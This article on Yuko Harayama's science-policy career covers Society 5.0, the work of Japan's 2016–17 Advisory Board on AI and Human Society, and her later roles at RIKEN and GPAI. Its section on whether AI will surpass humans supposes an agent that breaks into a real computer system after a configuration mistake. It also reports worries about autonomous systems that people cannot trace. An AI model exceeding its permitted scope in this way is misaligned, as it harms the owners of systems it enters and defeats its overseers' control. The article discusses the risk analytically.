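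The government later put less emphasis on Society 5.0. In the Seventh Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 27 March 2026, the Cabinet Office mentions it only once, as something to keep "in mind" while setting out a new goal. That goal is a "strong economy" that makes it possible to solve social problems, together with national security and well-being for each person. The Cabinet Office's earlier definition had paired growth with solving social problems, but the new goal makes the solutions depend on growth. Mizui, a Cabinet Office official, summarised the plan's six pillars in *The 7th Science, Technology, and Innovation Basic Plan of Japan* without mentioning Society 5.0.

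Parts of the idea survive without the name. The Seventh Plan's passage on smart cities still links shared data and digital twins to a "human-centred society". The plan aims for 180 local authorities and areas to have smart-city services that can exchange data in 2030, up from 80 in 2025. It also treats introducing new technology as a process of building agreement among citizens, companies, researchers and officials, which is close to what Harayama had wanted.

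## What did Harayama do on artificial intelligence, during the term and after it?

While on the Council, Harayama chaired the Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society, which spent ten months working out what questions AI raised for Japan. She presented its work abroad and tried to get it into the OECD's reports. After leaving government she went to RIKEN, and she now heads the Tokyo expert centre of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The board's work is well documented, but its influence on the international AI principles of 2019 is much harder to establish.

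### How the board came about and who sat on it

In the Fifth Basic Plan, the government had named AI, genetic testing and regenerative medicine as technologies that would force society to make ethical and legal decisions. On 24 May 2016 the cabinet approved that year's Comprehensive Strategy, in which the Council undertook to study the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of AI. The board first met six days later. It formally advised the science minister, according to a Cabinet Office briefing.

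Harayama's eleven fellow members were three specialists in law, two economists, a philosopher of education, a researcher on science and society, and four people from mathematics and AI. Eight ministries and government offices sent observers. One member, the mathematician Noriko Arai, led a project to build a program that could pass university entrance exams. Arai later recalled that Harayama had phoned her on a Sunday afternoon and talked for about an hour. She also recalled wondering whether such a group could agree on anything.

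The board held six meetings between May 2016 and January 2017, one of them closed to the public. It also ran an online survey in July that drew 110 responses, and a three-hour workshop with outside experts and students in October. Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo, discussed the board's cases with its visitors. By the board's last meeting, the museum had held 33 sessions with 150 people, who expressed hopes and worries about equally often, according to Cabinet Office minutes. Most of their comments matched points the board had already discussed, but some were new. One visitor thought it would be sad to come home to the family and find a self-driving car waiting instead of a parent. Another worried that if AI wrote a different novel for each reader, people would have less to talk about.

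### Why the board started with near-term technology

The members disagreed about how far ahead to look. At the second meeting, in July 2016, the labour lawyer Shinya Ouchi said he could roughly picture employment five or six years ahead but not twenty. Fumio Shimpo, who studies information law, feared that working from individual cases would lead to unnecessary rules and discourage research. Arai replied that a vague discussion could also discourage research, because ministries wouldn't know what to do with the result and companies would hesitate to develop products if the government seemed not to have considered the problems.

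Harayama settled on a compromise, according to minutes from the Cabinet Office of Japan. The board would start with technology that existed or was close, and keep the longer term in view. It would include digital technology beyond AI. It would also examine the reasons for people's anxiety instead of simply trying to reassure them. When Shimpo raised the problem of a self-driving car that can save one person only by sacrificing another, she said the board couldn't produce the right answer, but could make the problem visible, set out the existing options and show where they fell short.

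This made it easier for the members to agree, but it also limited what the ministries got from them. At the last meeting the economist Masazumi Wakatabe asked for policy recommendations. Harayama thought it would be difficult to give ministries specific ones at that stage and preferred to tell them what to take into account, especially where several policies affected one another. No ministry had to act on such advice, but Shimpo thought the board had been able to discuss such a wide range of subjects because it was only an informal discussion group.

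### The method

The board chose four areas of life: mobility, manufacturing, personal services, and conversation. A Cabinet Office call for public comments shows that there were five in July 2016, but the board later put finance under personal services, together with medicine. For each area the staff described a few plausible products, such as a ride-sharing service, a factory robot that learns from a skilled worker, and software that decides who gets a loan.

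The members then examined each product under six headings. The ethical, legal and social headings came from ELSI. The board added economic issues because of AI's effect on jobs, educational issues because children would grow up with the technology, and research and development because developers needed guidance.

The results went into a large table, with the areas side by side. Staff read across it, marked similar problems in the same colour and wrote a general statement for each group. For example, a self-driving car that crashes, a medical program that misdiagnoses and a translation program that misreads a contract all raise the question of who is liable.

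Harayama cared a good deal about this method. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan's minutes of the October meeting, she said that readers should be able to trace each general statement back to the cases behind it, and that people in other fields, such as medicine, could use the table for their own questions. Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, agreed. He said that discussion of AI and society easily becomes vague because anyone can comment on it, and that the method guarded against this.

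Its weakness is that the conclusions depend on the cases, and the board admitted that it couldn't list every case. The economist Noriyuki Yanagawa also pointed out that the table presented progress in AI as something that happens to society, leaving only the question of how to respond. Matsuo wanted the board to treat that progress as something people could steer. Harayama acknowledged that the board had started by assuming AI research would go ahead, and said the report should make this clear.

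### The self-driving car under six headings

The car was the board's most developed example. It would steer and adjust its speed on motorways and in traffic jams, make up for an older driver's slower reactions, and stop safely if the driver fell ill. The Cabinet Office of Japan published the questions the board had collected about it by October 2016:

- **Ethical:** Who decides what the car should protect first in an emergency? Should a person make every emergency decision except the decision to stop?
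- **Legal:** Who is responsible for an accident at each level of automation? How much privacy should people give up so that cameras can make the car safer?
- **Economic:** Insurers set premiums by the driver's age and experience. What happens to them when faulty software causes more of the accidents?
- **Educational:** How will drivers learn when to take over, and how far to trust the car?
- **Social:** May the state make older people use such a car? Could drivers of more and less automated cars come into conflict?
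- **Research and development:** How can engineers keep attackers out, make the car's priorities open to inspection, and hand control back to the driver smoothly?

Several of these questions are part of the same problem. To take over in time, a driver needs a clear warning, which depends on the car's design, and needs to know what the warning means, which depends on training. If the driver then crashes, a court has to decide whether the driver, the carmaker or someone else was at fault. In London that November, Harayama named the supplier of the data as another party that might be responsible.

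Liability remained contentious to the end. The January draft suggested insurance for accidents that are rare and hard to predict. Arai objected that a car trained on data might very occasionally do something nobody had chosen or foreseen, and that another maker's car might behave differently in the same situation. She had said earlier that a patient who tries a risky treatment has agreed to the risk, unlike someone killed by a car that lowers the number of deaths overall. Insurance can compensate the family, but it doesn't settle whether the public should accept such deaths. Harayama agreed that the wording was too vague and promised to work on it with the members individually.

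### The findings

The board issued its report on 24 March 2017. These were its main findings, as set out in the final headings from the Cabinet Office of Japan and the staff's summary of the draft in January:

| Heading | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Ethical | The balance between human and machine judgement will keep shifting. AI could influence or rank people without their knowing. |
| Legal | Clear liability and insurance would help people accept new technology. Lawmakers should weigh the risk of not using AI as well as the risk of using it. |
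| Economic | Tasks will change more than jobs disappear, but a mismatch of skills could cause unemployment and labour shortages at the same time. |
| Educational | People should learn what AI does well and badly, and schools should develop abilities that AI lacks. |
| Social | People should be free to use AI or avoid it. Policy should guard against new divides, discrimination and dependence. |
| Research and development | Developers should make AI secure, controllable and transparent, and work with the humanities and social sciences. |

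Arisa Ema, who researches science and society, had warned that the change to AI would be disorderly at first. Harayama went further, replying that economies might never reach the calm period afterwards, because the next technology would arrive before they had adjusted to the last. If she was right, retraining has to be a permanent service rather than a single programme.

Comments at the last meeting changed the text. Ouchi complained that the draft discussed jobs under economics, then society, then jobs again under education. In the final report, education directly follows economics. He also asked for education and employment policy to work together, and both now appear in the heading on what the state should do. Shimpo wanted privacy added to the passage on personal data, because programs that profile people can harm them without breaking any data protection rule. The final heading uses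 almost exactly the words he proposed.

The most serious gap in the board's work was probably its failure to deal properly with deliberate misuse. Ema had asked from the start about technology with both civilian and military uses. Harayama called the subject important but very delicate, and accepted at the end that the board had not covered it. Matsuo noted that cybersecurity experts begin by assuming there is an attacker, while the board had never decided whether to assume bad intentions.

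### Will AI surpass humans?

Harayama wanted to keep science fiction out of the main argument without ignoring people who feared it would come true, so the board put the topic in a separate column, "Will AI surpass humans?"

In the column, the Cabinet Office presents AI as working as its programmers intend. The board thought it almost impossible that AI would set its own goals, and improbable that it would threaten humanity's survival within a few decades. According to the January summary, the experts it consulted saw little chance that superintelligence would grow out of existing methods such as machine learning. But the board thought that preparing for the worst, however unlikely, and its own more down-to-earth approach could both be valid, and that the relationship between them needed more thought.

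That forecast dates from 2017, and AI has changed a good deal since. The Liberal Democratic Party of Japan's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) describes AI agents that make their own plans, use other software, check the results and choose what to do next. People still set these agents' goals, so this doesn't refute the claim about AI setting its own goals, but a system that chooses its own steps can do things its makers never intended.

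Suppose testers tell an agent to break into a simulated computer system, but a configuration mistake connects the agent to the internet and it breaks into a real one. The agent isn't working as its programmers intend, but it hasn't chosen its own final goal either, because the testers set the task. The forecast about humanity's survival covers several decades, so nobody can know yet whether it is right.

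At the last meeting, board member Kazuo Hashimoto, who had worked on AI since the 1980s boom, said that a program that turns data into a decision does limited harm by itself. He was worried about autonomous systems that act on their decisions, learn from the results, share what they learn with other systems and draw on knowledge from the internet. Such systems might learn faster than their designers had ever imagined, and people might no longer be able to trace what they did. Harayama replied that the report dealt with cases where people and AI shared a decision and the balance between them needed care. Arai thought Hashimoto's problem belonged in separate research. Both replies made sense for a report on near-term products, but they left the harder case of autonomous systems for later.

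### Taking the work abroad

Harayama started presenting the board's work well before it was finished. In October 2016 she spoke to science ministers in Kyoto, at a symposium with the French embassy, and to young leaders from the World Economic Forum. An appendix from Japan's Cabinet Office also lists her talk at an OECD forum on AI on 17 November.

Twelve days later she spoke in London, at a UK–Japan meeting hosted by the Royal Society. In her slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Harayama, 2016), she asked whether people could accept being "insidiously manipulated by AI" into changing their minds. She limited the discussion to technology that would soon be available, "not science fiction!", but her closing list of policy problems included transparency, liability and "off switches". She also called for a dialogue with everyone affected, in Japan and abroad.

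Harayama concentrated on the OECD because she wanted to get the board's ideas into its reports and, if possible, guide the international debate. In October she told the board that the OECD was about to start a large digitalisation project for 2017 and 2018, and that governments cite OECD reports in their own work.

### Did the board influence the principles of 2019?

Japan's government adopted its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in March 2019. The OECD agreed on its AI principles in May, and the G20 countries, under Japan's presidency, adopted principles drawn from them in June. Much of the evidence suggests that this series began with a different group rather than with Harayama's board.

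The communications ministry had its own council on AI, which met before the board existed. The ministry's minutes of the council's first meeting, on 2 February 2016, list Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo as chair. By April the council had drafted eight principles for AI development. The communications minister presented them to the G7 countries at the end of that month, and they won support. The ministry also paid for and co-hosted the OECD forum at which Harayama spoke. Tsuchiya (2018) lists two further steps in 2017: a G7 ministers' declaration in Turin that endorsed "human centric AI", and an OECD conference on AI in Paris, held with the ministry.

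In May 2018 the Cabinet Office opened a new council, chaired by Sudo, to write Japan's AI principles. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the first meeting, *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), list at least two other people from his earlier council, Susumu Hirano and Takehiro Ohya. Harayama's term had probably ended by then. The last sign of her AI work for the Council is a policy discussion with researchers and companies on 1 February 2018, which the Cabinet Office lists her as attending.

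Ichikawa (2025) explains the ministry's wide influence by how the Cabinet Office is staffed. The Cabinet Office writes strategies for the whole government but depends on short-term staff, mostly from the communications and economy ministries, the only two with AI expertise. People who had worked on the ministry's principles were therefore the obvious ones to turn to.

The clearest direct influence between the two groups went from the ministry to the board. At the October meeting, staff explained that they had written the research and development section to fit the ministry's eight principles, which they listed in a footnote.

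Harayama's influence on the 2019 principles is plausible but mostly indirect. The Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* relies on Society 5.0, which came from the plan she had helped to prepare. Her London slides, from ten months before the Turin declaration, describe a move from "technology-driven" to "human-centered" policy, although others used such language too. Education, one of the seven Japanese principles, was a main heading for her board and is not among the ministry's original eight, but many people were worried about AI and education by 2019. None of this shows that a particular idea in the principles came from her board.

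The effects inside Japan are only a little clearer. At the last meeting the science minister, Yosuke Tsuruho, promised to reflect the results in the 2017 Comprehensive Strategy. An education ministry official described a research programme on people and information technology as a way to take up the board's proposals. The programme had chosen 11 projects from 67 applications, and Ema and Shimpo led two of them. But it had invited applications the previous summer, eight months before the board reported, so it can't have been started because of the board.

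### RIKEN and the Global Partnership on AI

In 2020 Harayama became an executive director of RIKEN. The institute's AI centre had opened in April 2016 and had a group studying AI in society. Shoko Suzuki, the philosopher of education on Harayama's board, had joined that group by January 2017.

Harayama returned to international AI policy in her present post. Governments launched GPAI, with a secretariat at the OECD, in June 2020 to support practical projects on responsible AI. In July 2024 they merged it with the OECD's work on AI and kept the GPAI name for the combined partnership, which is based on the OECD's 2019 principles. GPAI's expert centres help specialists from different countries carry out joint projects.

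The Tokyo centre is part of the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the communications ministry. So Harayama now works within the arrangement that the ministry did much to build, in partnership with the organisation she tried to influence in 2016.
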